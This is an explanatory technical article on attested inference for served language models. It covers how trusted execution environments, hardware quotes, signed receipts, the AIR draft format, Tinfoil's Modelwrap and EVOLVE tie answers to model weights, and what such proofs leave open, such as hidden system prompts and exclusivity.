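# What signed prompts and responses prove about a served AI model, and what they leave open

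## How protected hardware signs a model's answers

Most people and companies use large language models through an API, a programming interface to somebody else's servers. The customer sends a prompt and the name of a model, and gets text back. The operator of the servers controls what runs under that name. It could run a smaller model, or run the named model at lower numerical precision or with an extra hidden instruction, and the customer would still get fluent text and the usual bill. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems after training, includes deployers who lie about which model they serve among the adversaries a regulator has to plan for. Outside audits catch some substitutions, but the more sensitive audits need the model's weights, which customers of a closed model don't have.

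Attested inference is meant to prove, using hardware, which model produced an answer. The operator runs the model inside a protected part of a machine, which the operator can start but cannot then read or alter. Software inside it signs each prompt and response together with a fingerprint of the model. In May 2026, Ansari reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and AWS Bedrock and found that none of them issued a certificate tying each answer to its input and the model's weights. Some smaller services do issue signed receipts, though with gaps. NanoGPT's *TEE verification* guide describes such receipts for some of the models to which it forwards requests.

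An operator can sign its answers without special hardware, but the signature then proves little. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for checking commercial model APIs by cryptography alone, such a signature is just a statement by the party under suspicion. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signing API calls without protected hardware, acknowledges that if the signer is malicious, the signature proves only that this signer signed. Protected hardware moves the trust from the operator to the company that made the chip.

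### Hashes, signatures and walled-off memory

A hash function turns any file or text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 32 bytes long in the common SHA-256. Changing one bit of the input changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify something much larger. A weight hash, computed from the files of numbers that training produced, identifies hundreds of gigabytes in 32 bytes.

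A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder signed exactly those bytes. A nonce is a random number that the checking party generates for each check and expects to find in the signed message, so that nobody can pass off an old signature as a new one.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a machine that the hardware isolates from everything else on it, including the operating system and the machine's administrators. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes a TEE as having memory that even the operating system's kernel cannot read, debugging tools switched off, and the ability to produce a signed proof of the code inside. For language models, the TEE usually encloses a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential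 virtual machine. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

Encrypting memory is not enough to protect a virtual machine from the operator. The operator still controls the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, and the hypervisor decides which piece of physical memory sits behind each address. It could restore an old encrypted page, or swap one page for another, without decrypting anything. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's design, describes a table that prevents this. The table has one entry for every 4-kilobyte page, recording which virtual machine owns the page and at which address it belongs. The hardware checks the table whenever the virtual machine accesses its private memory, so software inside either reads what it last wrote there or gets a fault. This matters as much as secrecy for receipts, because an operator who could roll back memory could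 change the data used by the program that signs them.

According to the same primer, the operator can still deny the virtual machine processor time, watch which memory pages it accesses, and exploit a bug in the software inside it just as on any other computer.

### From the chip to the receipt

The operator starts the TEE and can load any software into it, so running in a TEE doesn't show that a program is trustworthy. But the hardware takes a measurement, a hash of the software and settings present at the start. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) describe how this works on Intel's TDX in *PAL\*M*, a system for attesting what happens to large models in training and use. A trusted Intel module hashes the virtual machine's contents while the hypervisor builds it. Later, at the request of software inside the virtual machine, the processor produces a report with that measurement,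 a measurement of the Intel module itself, and a field the software can fill with anything. Because the report passes through the untrusted hypervisor, the processor adds a keyed checksum. A small dedicated Intel program, the quoting enclave, verifies the checksum and converts the report into a quote, a signed statement that outsiders can check. The enclave signs with its own attestation key, which a chain of certificates links to Intel (*Proof of Cloud*, 2025).

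The free field is where the next link goes. Software in the TEE generates a fresh pair of keys and puts a hash of the public one into the field before it asks for the quote. In simplified form:

`quote = Sign_chip(measurement, H(public key))`

Here H stands for a hash and Sign_chip for a signature whose key traces back to the chip maker. From a valid quote the verifier (a customer, say, or an auditor) learns that a genuine chip started software with this measurement, and that the software presented this key as its own. Whether the private key really stays inside depends on how somebody wrote the software, and the measurement pins down which software that is. NanoGPT's guide shows what the field holds in a live service: a hash over the digest of the gateway's set of keys, the customer's nonce and a label for the purpose, and then 32 zero bytes. (A gateway is a server that takes in requests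 and passes them on to other machines.)

The main reason to use a second key is that having the chip sign every answer is slow. *Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, describes a private chat prototype built at Stanford. The opening check of its processor and GPU, including trips to Microsoft's and NVIDIA's servers, added 2 to 6 seconds to each chat. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, by Duddu and He (2026), the chip attests the second key once, and everything afterwards is signed with that key. The paper also describes a way to cover a batch of answers with one hardware signature. With four customers, the software hashes each one's query and answer into a value L, then gets a hardware signature on only H(H(L_A, L_B), H(L_C, L_D)). Customer C receives L_C, L_D and the hash of the other pair, which is enough to recompute the signed value without learning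 anything about anyone else's text.

Now the key, k, can sign exchanges:

`receipt = Sign_k(H(prompt), H(response), weight hash, configuration, nonce or time)`

The core method comes from *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), in which a TEE signs hashes of a model, an input and an output as evidence that the model gives that output on that input. Later designs also cover the configuration, which is everything besides the weights that shapes an answer, such as the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), small add-on weights, the number format and the sampling settings. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) hashes the system prompt and the scoring rubric along with the applicant's text, and takes the time from an outside timestamping authority. If a receipt's configuration entry leaves out the system prompt, the receipt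 doesn't show which system prompt was used.

To check a receipt, the customer hashes its saved prompt and response and compares the result with the receipt. It verifies the signature with the public key, checks that a hash of that key appears in the quote, and follows the quote's certificates to the chip maker. These steps are routine, but the customer's own program has to do them correctly. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), on sealing the relay servers between customers and models, counts the verifier's code among the things that must be right for the guarantee to hold.

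The weight hash deserves more suspicion than the other entries because software computes it, not the chip. The measurement usually covers the server software, which loads the weights afterwards. *Attestable Audit* (2026) works through a case in which the server is open source and the weights are secret. The server hashes whatever weights it loaded, and the verifier trusts the hash because it has read the server's code. Duddu and He hash the weights once at startup and reuse the result for every answer. Either way, a program that hashed one file and then ran another would still produce receipts with valid signatures, and only someone who read the program would find out. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft for a common receipt format, warns that a model hash does not by itself prove that those weights ran.

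A customer of a closed model can't recompute the weight hash without the weights. It can see that Monday's receipts and Friday's carry the same hash, so the files did not change in between. But it has to rely on the developer, or on an auditor who has handled the files, to confirm that the hash belongs to the model on the price list.

### What the verifier has to know beforehand

A verifier also needs a known value to compare the measurement with. The measurement is a string of bytes, and on its own it shows only that a genuine chip started some particular software, not which software. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the reference document on attestation from the body that sets internet standards, calls the known value a reference value and distinguishes it from the manufacturer's endorsement of the chip. The reference value and the endorsement can come from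 different parties. Intel can vouch for the processor, but that doesn't establish whether the program running on it is an honest model server.

Biderman and colleagues computed the launch measurement themselves, once, and published it as the reference value. They also admitted that their Microsoft Azure machines ran closed virtual-machine code, so anyone using the demo still had to trust Azure. Whenever the operator publishes the reference value and nobody outside can read the software behind it, a match shows only that the software is still the one the operator chose. Outsiders learn much more from a match when they can read the source, build it themselves and get the same measurement.

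A nonce in the quote shows that the chip signed after the verifier sent the nonce. The IETF document recommends nonces where the attesting machine has no trustworthy clock, and in many TEEs today the only clock is outside, under the operator's control. The IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft on putting such evidence into certificate requests, points out that the nonce forces a new signature, but the other contents may date from whenever the machine last collected them. A quote signed this minute may carry a measurement from a startup three weeks ago. That measurement would look the same even if an attacker broke into the running software last week. Tsyrulnikov notes that services also tend to take the quote at startup and not for every answer. The receipt for an answer shows that a key tied to the measured software signed it.

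All of this depends on the chip. *FlashProve-Next* lists what the verifier must trust: the vendor's root keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces). Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, such as devices on the memory bus and swapped GPUs, from their threat model. This exclusion is common but awkward here, because the party under suspicion often has the machine in its own building.

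### The GPU's own evidence

Most of a language model's arithmetic happens on a GPU, a separate chip connected to the processor by a data link, and the processor's measurement does not cover it. Chantasantitam and colleagues treat the GPU as untrusted until it has produced its own evidence, because the operator's hypervisor assigns the device to the virtual machine.

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can sign an attestation report on their firmware and driver. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the feature, describes how the GPU derives the signing key from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware. Five certificates connect this key to NVIDIA. In confidential-computing mode, the GPU's links carry only encrypted data. On the Blackwell generation, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), this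 includes the connections between GPUs as well as the one to the processor, and the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation has passed.

An operator could combine a genuine quote from the processor in use with a genuine report from a GPU in a different machine. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of protected machines, anchors trust in the processor and includes the GPU's evidence in the machine's combined report. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts the GPU's report in the free field of the Intel quote, so that a single proof covers both. Not every service links the two. NanoGPT warns that one older type of report contains GPU evidence that the quote does not cover, so nothing shows whose GPUs produced it. The GPU's report also covers only firmware, driver and mode, so proof of the model's identity still depends on the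 software in the processor's TEE.

### Provenance and exclusivity

When every link holds, the receipt supports the provenance claim that this response came from this model on this prompt. An inspector might want the same signatures to support a much larger exclusivity claim that nothing else happened, meaning that no other computation ran, nobody kept a second copy of the weights, and nobody trained the model further.

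Suppose a company has promised a regulator to serve one approved model and to stop training it. It hands over a million valid receipts for Tuesday, but that same day a rack of ordinary GPUs in the next hall was fine-tuning a copy of the same weights. The receipts are still correct, but no number of them from the first hall would reveal the fine-tuning, because the GPUs doing it were never asked to sign anything. The copy may not have come from the TEE at all. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention that an insecure backup elsewhere could undo the weights' secrecy, though their paper covers only that secrecy while the model is answering.

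Neither claim shows whether an answer is true or safe. If a model running in a TEE invents a court case, the receipt for that answer is still valid. Duddu and colleagues recognized, when they first proposed signing inputs, outputs and models together, that the signature is useful only to someone who knows how good the model is. They suggested chaining it to a second attestation, in which a TEE runs the model on a test set and signs the score together with the same weight hash.

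## The proposed internet standard for an Attested Inference Receipt

The *Attested Inference Receipt* (AIR) draft proposes a common format for receipts, so that an auditor doesn't need a separate checking program for each service. Borys Tsyrulnikov, of the company Cyntrisec, posted the first version in March 2026 and version 02 on 5 July. Anyone may post an Internet-Draft, and the IETF has not adopted this one, which expires in January 2027. Its category is "informational", so it would not become an internet standard even if the IETF published it. Cyntrisec wrote both implementations listed in the draft.

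Tsyrulnikov argues that neither platform attestation nor ordinary logs give an outsider a signed object that ties one request and its answer to a model and a machine. Platform attestation, the process that produces a quote, shows what software a machine was running, usually at a single moment. Logs record individual requests, but each service writes them in its own way and often nobody signs them. AIR is meant to fill this gap with a signed receipt for each request, tied to one model and one TEE.

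### Who vouches for each field

An AIR receipt has sixteen required fields and two optional ones, and is usually under a kilobyte. The server software inside the TEE fills in and signs the fields, while the hardware signs only the quote. The signature therefore shows that the software made certain statements, but the verifier must check separately which are true.

The model's name and version are free text chosen by the operator, and nothing verifies them. The model hash is more useful because a verifier can compare it with a known hash for the model. An optional field gives the hash scheme, which specifies what was hashed. This can be a single weight file, several weight files joined in order of filename, or a manifest, which lists files with a hash for each. A manifest can also include configuration files and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that a model reads. Without the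 scheme, a verifier can still compare the hash with a known value but can't recompute it from the files. Proof that the software loaded those files has to come from elsewhere, such as the method of Tinfoil (2026), which gives the TEE's kernel a hash of the weights at boot.

A customer can check the request and response hashes on its own by hashing its saved copies. A match shows that the software signed those bytes. Tsyrulnikov concedes that it does not show that the response is the model's output for that request. The software also determines what counts as "the request", and the text that reaches the model may differ. Short texts also create a privacy problem, because anyone who obtains the receipt for a yes-or-no answer can hash both words and see which one matches. Mixing a secret random value into the hash prevents this, but then the customer needs that value to check the receipt.

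Two fields connect the receipt to the hardware. The first is a hash of the raw quote on Intel TDX, or of the equivalent signed document on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the other kind of TEE the draft covers. The second repeats the measurements. The software copies these into the receipt and could write anything there, so they count as evidence only after the verifier has obtained the quote, validated it and found the same values in it, byte for byte. On TDX, the registers that identify the application are optional in the format, so the verifier has to require them. Otherwise, a receipt could leave out the measurement that shows which model server was running.

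The software takes the receipt's timestamp from the machine's clock, which on Nitro is the host's clock. It also reports how many milliseconds the answer took and its peak memory use. An inspector can't reliably use these two numbers to spot side computations, because nothing independent confirms them and an odd value isn't grounds for a verifier to reject the receipt. The draft's own sample receipt passes every layer of checks even though it lists a time of 77 milliseconds and a peak memory of 0 megabytes, which is impossible for a running model.

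The security mode is either "production" or "evaluation". Tsyrulnikov forbids verifiers to treat "production" as evidence that a receipt is trustworthy, since a dishonest program would write that too. The field is useful only because an honest test server marks its receipts "evaluation", so that verifiers in real use reject them. The IETF group behind the token format that AIR builds on had planned a field for a device's own rating of its security, but dropped it before publication because such a rating proves nothing.

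### One key and four layers of checks

The software must use its signing key only for AIR receipts, not for encrypted connections, login tokens or audit logs, so that anything the key has signed is a receipt. If the software signed log entries with that key, an attacker might get it to log a string of bytes that could also pass for a receipt, and would then have a valid signature on an answer that no model gave.

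The verifier also needs to know that the signing key belongs to the software in the quote. On TDX, one construction in the draft fills all 64 bytes of the quote's free field with a hash over the signing key, the key for the encrypted connection, a nonce and some labels. This stops an attack described by Tsyrulnikov, in which somebody who has stolen the signing key obtains a genuine quote for other software, puts that quote's hash into new receipts and signs them with the stolen key. The signature and the quote are each valid, so a verifier will notice the mismatch only by looking for this particular key inside the quote.

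Checking the receipt itself takes four layers, in a fixed order, and a failure in any of them ends the process:

1. The verifier's program inspects the outer structure. It rejects anything over 65,536 bytes, any signature algorithm but the prescribed one, and any header that the signature doesn't cover.
2. It verifies the signature. Until this succeeds it may not read any of the fields.
3. It decodes the fields and confirms that all the required ones are present, that they have the right lengths and that there are no unknown ones.
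4. It applies the verifier's own policy, for example on how old a receipt may be, which nonce and model hash it should contain, and whether the same receipt has turned up before.

A receipt can pass all four layers even if no TEE was involved. The layers check a signature against a key that somebody supplied, which an ordinary laptop can produce. To conclude that the answer came from protected hardware, the verifier must also validate the quote, find the signing key in it and compare the measurements. It must then judge whether those measurements belong to acceptable software, with debugging off and firmware up to date. Tsyrulnikov requires verifiers to report which of these two levels they reached, so that nobody presents a signature check as hardware evidence.

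Cyntrisec's own software reaches the higher level only on Nitro. On Intel TDX and Google's Confidential Space, its receipts refer to a quote from startup, while separate evidence ties the signing key to the hardware. Under the draft, evidence split this way doesn't count as proof of hardware origin. Cyntrisec's one GPU test, on an NVIDIA H100, used Google's platform, and the receipt covered only the CPU because this version of AIR leaves out GPU evidence. Large language models need GPUs, so the full check for them was still future work in July 2026.

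### What a valid receipt leaves open

Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that a receipt that passes every check, including those on the quote, still doesn't prove that the answer is correct, that the operator deleted the customer's data or that the service complies with any regulation. It doesn't prove when the model ran either, since the quote usually dates from startup and the software writes the time itself. A nonce solves this for the customer who sent it, but an auditor a year later didn't see it issued and can't conclude anything from it.

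The auditor also can't tell whether the receipts are complete. The software should number them, but the count starts again after every restart, and Tsyrulnikov warns that a sequence without gaps doesn't prove that the operator submitted every receipt. A public log run by somebody else could record when each receipt arrived, but it couldn't detect one that the operator never sent. This is a serious limit for the exclusivity claim. An inspector with receipts 1 to 5,000 doesn't know whether there was a 5,001st, let alone what the same machines did without issuing receipts.

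A receipt also covers only what the signing software observed. If the signer is a gateway, as with some receipts from Phala and NanoGPT, the model ran on another machine, which requires separate evidence.

### Settings that change the answer but not the weight hash

The same weights can give very different answers depending on how the operator runs them. A receipt meant to show what produced an answer has to cover at least seven settings besides the weights. AIR has no separate field for any of them, though other fields cover some under certain conditions.

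| Setting | Effect on the answer | What covers it in an AIR receipt |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | The request hash, if the customer sent the prompt; nothing, if the operator adds it later |
| Chat template | Marks for the model who wrote which message | The model hash, if it comes from a manifest that lists the template file |
| Adapters | Change the model's behaviour through small add-on weights | The model hash, if the manifest lists the adapter files |
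| Number format | Rounds the weights more or less coarsely | The model hash, for the format of the stored files; nothing, for a conversion after loading |
| Context length | Limits how much text the model can take into account | Nothing |
| Sampling settings | Determine how the server picks each next word from the model's scores | The request hash, if the customer sent them and the software hashes the whole request; nothing, for the operator's defaults |
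| Seed | Fixes the random choices made in sampling | As for sampling settings |

The operator can also cover any of these settings by building it into the software image that the hardware measures at startup, so that changing the setting changes the measurement. This helps only a verifier who knows what is in the image and knows that the server doesn't accept settings from elsewhere.

Tsyrulnikov doesn't mention chat templates, adapters or context length, but he discusses runtime changes to the number format and warns that the model hash identifies the files, not the exact computation. A related draft by Sharif defines a separate signed record for quantization, the rounding of weights to fewer bits. Tsyrulnikov lists sampling settings, the seed, and separate hashes for the system prompt, retrieved documents and tool calls as candidates for a later version, but doesn't commit to a date. He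 doesn't expect signing the sampling settings to help much. A customer could reject a receipt that states the wrong temperature (the setting for how random the word choice is). But they couldn't catch a false statement by running the request again, because GPUs in normal service don't reproduce their results bit for bit.

The type of GPU belongs on the list too, at least for anyone who wants to repeat an answer exactly. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, used 1,000 prompts to test an inference system they had built to be reproducible. They hashed the prompt, the model's scores and the output text together. The hashes matched in all 10,000 runs on two machines with NVIDIA H100s, but never between an H100 and the older A100. The scores differed by only about one ten-millionth, and because the hash included them, the result doesn't show how often the text itself changed.

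### Two receipts, one hidden system prompt

Suppose a customer asks a model "Where should I put my savings?" on Monday and again in a new chat on Tuesday. On Monday the server passes the question straight to the model. On Tuesday the operator has added an instruction to recommend a certain bank whenever possible. The server reads this instruction from a settings file that the hardware doesn't measure, and it hashes each request as it arrives from the customer.

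No field in the two receipts gives the customer a reason to suspect anything. Both contain the same model name, version and hash, and their request hashes match because the customer typed the same words. The quote and the measurements are also the same, since the operator hasn't changed or restarted the server software. The field for the operator's policy version changes only if the operator decides to change it. The identifier, time and sequence number differ, as they do between any two receipts. The response hashes differ too, but random sampling would probably have produced two different answers anyway. Tuesday's answer may have taken slightly longer because the model had more text to read, but the customer can't distinguish that from a delay caused by a busy server.

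Different server software could hash the complete text just before the model reads it. The hash would then cover the added instruction, so the customer's own hash of the question would not match Tuesday's receipt. The customer would learn that somebody had added something, but not what it was. However, an honest service with a system prompt would have to give customers the prompt so that they could check the request hash.

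Alternatively, the operator could put the system prompt into the measured image and have the server refuse any other. Tuesday's instruction would then need a new image, which would change the measurement. On TDX, the customer would see this change only if it had insisted on the optional registers for the application. The separate system-prompt hash on Tsyrulnikov's list would be simpler. Monday's and Tuesday's receipts would differ in that field, and the operator could keep the wording secret. But the software would compute this hash too, so somebody would still have to read the software to confirm that it hashes the prompt it uses.

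### Signing the model's name instead

In some schemes, the operator signs the model's name with its own key, without hardware attestation. Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature* explains how customers of EigenAI, a service for running open models, can check such a signature. Eigen Labs, a blockchain company, signs a string that joins a blockchain network's number, the model's name, the prompt and the output without separators. The guide's example is `1gpt-oss-120b-f16HelloWorldAI response here`. The string contains no weight hash, measurement, seed or sampling settings. The "f16" refers to a number format, but only as part of the model's name.

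A valid signature proves only that Eigen Labs put this model name next to this text, whichever model ran. Eigen Labs overstates this when it tells customers that the signature proves the model, prompt and output are authentic. The signature also wouldn't show the hidden instruction from the savings example, because the signed prompt contains only the messages the customer sent. Those messages are joined without separators, so "Hello" and "World" give the same signed text as the single message "HelloWorld", and the signature can't show whether a sentence was in the system prompt or in the user's question.

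*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) proposes another receipt with a signed model name and no TEE. Its request hash covers the whole request, including any sampling settings the customer sent. Chueayen is more careful about what the signature means, and lists "that the claimed model ran" among the things that need platform attestation. Flores points out in another draft that the serving party normally just asserts which model answered, and nobody verifies it. A signed name improves on this somewhat, because the operator can't later deny having made the claim.

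In the full EigenAI design, other people can test that claim by repeating the computation. Each request fixes the software container, GPU type, driver, sampling policy and seed, and the operator posts a deposit. If someone disputes an answer, a committee runs the request again inside TEEs, and the operator loses money if the output differs by a single byte. Alves and colleagues report that their reproducible GPU code keeps 95 to 98% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard library, so Tsyrulnikov's objection about irreproducible results applies to ordinary services but not to one built this way. Repeating the request would also expose the hidden instruction, because the committee would run only what the customer had sent and would get an answer without the plug for the bank. The committee needs the model's weights, which are easy to get for open models and much harder to get for closed ones.

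Most of this was still a plan in the spring of 2026. In April, Eigen Labs' *EigenAI Overview* described plans to publish the company's inference software so that anyone with H100s could repeat their own requests. Checks by independent operators were a target for the general release. In May, Eigen Labs' *Use EigenAI* listed two models, and customers still had to ask for access. The company also has a separate service in public alpha, Darkbloom, which Eigen Labs' *Cost-Efficient Private AI Inference on Verified Macs* presents as a way to run models on other people's idle Apple computers. Darkbloom's answers include details about the Mac that handled the request. Its documentation describes these details as statements by Darkbloom's own coordinating server, not receipts signed by Apple. Only some answers also include a signature and a response hash from the Mac itself.

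## Tinfoil's method for tying weights to the attestation

A signed model name proves nothing about the weights, and the weight hash in an AIR receipt is only as reliable as the software that computed it. Tinfoil (2026) describes a method called Modelwrap, which puts the hash into the hardware's measurement instead. Tinfoil is a company that serves models from TEEs and rents out TEEs where customers can run their own models.

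The hardware measures a virtual machine as it starts, but the model server reads the weights afterwards, from a disk the operator controls. The measurement is therefore the same whichever weights are on the disk.

Tinfoil considered two simpler solutions. The operator could build the weights into the virtual machine's image, which the hardware measures, but every model would then need its own image, mostly repeating the same system software. Alternatively, software could check the developer's signature on the weight files after downloading them, but Tinfoil objects that a malicious hypervisor could then change the disk before the server reads it. With Modelwrap, the measurement covers both the expected hash of the weights and the code that rejects any data that doesn't match it.

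### From a Hugging Face version to the measurement

Modelwrap starts from a model on Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish open weights. A commit, a long string that names one state of the model's files, specifies the exact version. Modelwrap downloads the files, checks them against Hugging Face's checksums and packs them into a read-only disk image. A standard Linux tool then computes a tree of hashes over the image, ending in a single 32-byte root hash.

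The root hash goes into a configuration file, together with the server's software image and its start-up options. As Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* explains, the company puts a hash of this file on the kernel command line, the line of settings that Linux receives when it boots. The hardware measures that line, so a verifier can follow a chain from the quote to the weights:

`measurement → kernel command line → hash of configuration file → root hash → weights`

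At boot, a program inside the virtual machine compares the configuration file with the hash on the command line. For models that need GPUs, it also checks each GPU's report that it is in confidential-computing mode, and stops the boot if that check fails. Before the model server starts, the kernel makes the weights available through dm-verity, a part of Linux that checks each disk block against the root hash when the server reads it. If the block doesn't match, the server gets an error and no data. These checks happen outside the server, so Tinfoil can run open-source server software without changing it.

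The configuration file also includes some of the settings that AIR leaves open. If the operator uses a start-up option to limit the context length or convert the weights to a coarser number format, that option is in the file, and changing it changes the measurement.

Before sending a prompt, Tinfoil's client program checks the quote, compares its measurement with the one in a public log, and confirms that the encrypted connection ends at a key authenticated by the quote. These checks assure the customer at the time, but by themselves they don't leave a signed record of each answer that an auditor could examine a year later.

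In Tinfoil's own API, the client checks a router in one TEE, and the router checks the TEE that runs the model. The router's program fixes which code repository belongs to which model name, but it takes the expected measurement from that repository's latest release. Tinfoil could therefore switch to other weights by publishing a release, and the client's check of the router would still pass. It couldn't do so secretly, because each release goes into a log whose entries nobody can delete. But a customer who wants to know which weights answered has to look up the release, which the router lists for every model.

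### Checking one block at a time

The tree of hashes is called a Merkle tree. Suppose the whole model fits into four blocks of 4 KB, B1 to B4. Modelwrap hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left:

`h1 = H(B1), h2 = H(B2), h3 = H(B3), h4 = H(B4)`

`h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4)`

`root = H(h12, h34)`

When the server reads B3, the kernel hashes the block to get h3 and fetches h4 and h12 from the disk. It then computes h34 and the root, and compares the root with the root hash in the configuration file. If the operator has changed even one weight in B3, h3, h34 and the computed root all change. The operator can also tamper with h4 and h12, which are on the same untrusted disk, but would have to find false values that still produce the right root, and SHA-256 makes that impractical.

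The kernel can check B3 without reading the other three blocks. With one ordinary hash over the whole file, it would have to read everything before it could verify the first block, and the operator could change the disk between that check and the loading.

The real tree is wider. According to the *dm-verity* page of the Linux kernel documentation, each node combines as many hashes as fit into a block, which is 128 for 32-byte hashes and 4,096-byte blocks. Kimi K2, a large open model, takes up 554 GB, or about 135 million blocks, and four layers of hashes connect them to the root. The hashes take up roughly 1/128 as much space as the weights, which matches the 0.8% of extra storage that Tinfoil measured.

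Building the image took 5 seconds for a 549 MB model and 13 minutes 25 seconds for Kimi K2, but the operator does this only once per version. The delay in loading is more noticeable. With a fast disk and an empty cache, loading takes about 80% longer with the checks on, though the model normally loads only once, when the server starts. Tinfoil expects to recover some of that time with Linux 6.19, which speeds up such reads by about 35%.

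A verifier has to know how the operator configured dm-verity, because some options weaken the check. One makes the kernel log a bad block but still return its data. Another checks each block only the first time the server reads it, which misses changes made to the disk while the machine is running. Neither option changes the root hash, so someone has to read the boot code to see whether they are set. Tinfoil publishes that code, and the measurement covers it. A dm-verity disk also normally has a header describing its format, which the operator could tamper with. According to Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026), the documentation of the packing tool, the virtual machine ignores the header and derives the format from attested values.

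### Open weights and private weights

If a model's weights are open, anyone can download the same version from Hugging Face, run Modelwrap on it and compare root hashes. If the hashes match, the TEE is set up to load exactly those files. Few customers will want to download half a terabyte for this check, but one outsider who does can expose a mismatch for everyone.

This only works if the tool produces the same image every time, because the root hash depends on how the files are arranged on the disk as well as on their contents. Tinfoil's *Model weights* guide describes numbered specifications that freeze the layout, and the tool fixes the versions of the programs it uses. The tool also mixes a hash of the model's name and version into the tree. An unchanged root hash therefore means that the weights are the same, but a changed one may reflect only a new name or version.

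With private weights, a customer can learn only that the model has stayed the same, just as with the weight hash in a receipt. If a company has served a small model under its flagship's name since the first day, the root hash never changes and every check passes. Tinfoil promises users of private models only that they can verify they are getting the same model each time, which is fair, but much less than most people would understand by "verified model".

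An auditor with some access to the weights can make the hash more informative. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes an arrangement in which a lab puts its weights in a TEE and an auditor supplies tests, then receives the results without seeing the weights. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tried the method on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. Confidential computing made ordinary use 5 to 7% slower and runs that recorded the model's internal activity about a third slower. If the auditor published the results with the root hash, customers could at least confirm that they were using the model that got those scores.

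Modelwrap doesn't prevent copying. The disk image is an ordinary file, and a second machine could load it without changing the first machine's measurement. To keep the weights from Tinfoil, the developer of a private model can encrypt the image and give the key only to an attested TEE, but the developer still has the originals. The root hash therefore doesn't support the exclusivity claim.

### Between loading and answering

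Once the weights are in GPU memory, the server no longer reads them from disk, so dm-verity no longer checks them and doesn't slow down responses. But the root hash in the quote describes only the weights the server loaded. If somebody later changes them in memory, the quote stays the same.

The protections on the TEE's memory and the GPU link make this hard to do from outside. An attacker is more likely to go through the software inside, by exploiting a bug or by using an intended feature, since some model servers accept new weights while running. Memory faults are also possible. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that an attacker can flip bits in the memory of some NVIDIA GPUs and reduce a model's accuracy by up to 80%.

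The Trusted Model Environment, which Duddu and He presented in September 2026, has the same gap, although it handles the weights differently. At startup, it computes a single hash of the model's weights, including any small add-on weights. This took 58 to 65 seconds for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The signature on each answer covers this stored hash, the system prompt, the input and the output.

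Tinfoil's machine rejects any weights that are not in its configuration, while the Trusted Model Environment reports which weights it loaded and the verifier decides whether they are acceptable. For an auditor, the advantage of Duddu and He's design is that it produces a signed record for every answer, including the system prompt that AIR can miss. The advantage of Tinfoil's design is that the operator commits to the weights before the machine starts.

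Hashing the weights again before every answer would narrow the gap, but in Duddu and He's tests this would have added about a minute to answers that took two or three seconds. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) propose hashing the weights on the GPU, where they already are, and expect this to cut the time from minutes to seconds. Their method could run on the GPUs of 2025, but hardware proof that the GPU had done the hashing required an Intel technology that was not yet available.

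Another possibility is to check only part of the model each time. In *AttestLLM* (2025), a design for models that run on the user's own device, a TEE checks a few randomly chosen layers at regular intervals and stops the model if a check fails or the response comes too late. This catches lasting changes much better than brief ones. If an attacker has altered one layer out of 32 and each round checks four, ten rounds will miss it about one time in four, and an attacker who restores the layer between rounds may never be caught. *SILK* (2026) proposes a more thorough check, in which the accelerator authenticates data as it moves through memory during the computation. This has to be built into the accelerator, so an operator can't add it to existing GPUs.

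### EVOLVE: checking which program wrote the output

Even if the weights in memory are intact, another program could have written the answer. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with EVOLVE, a system for confidential virtual machines. Suppose such a machine contains a small model and a large one, and a customer asks for the large one. The measurement covers both, so it can't show which one answered. An attacker who found a bug in the software could send the request to the small model, and the quote would look the same.

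EVOLVE is meant to prove that the requested model ran and that nothing else wrote its output. Before deployment, a modified compiler redirects the program's memory writes to a monitor, except writes to local variables, which can't reach the protected areas. It also redirects indirect calls, where the program determines which function to call only while it is running. The monitor is part of the virtual machine's firmware, so the launch measurement covers it. Each model's code has its own range of memory addresses.

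When the customer sends a request with a nonce, the monitor stores the input and authorizes the large model. Code that the two models share counts as part of the large model for the length of this request. Whenever some code tries to write to the output area, the monitor looks at the address from which the attempt came. It allows the write if the address belongs to the large model or the shared code. If the address belongs to the small model, the monitor records a violation. (The paper's main text has the monitor block such a write, while the appendix lets it through, but the violation goes on record either way.)

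The monitor keeps this record in four flags:

- The requested model started.
- It finished.
- No code made a forbidden memory write.
- No code made a forbidden indirect call.

At the end, the monitor puts the flags, the input, the output and the nonce into the free field of the quote. The verifier checks the quote and the measurement, and rejects the output unless all four flags are 1.

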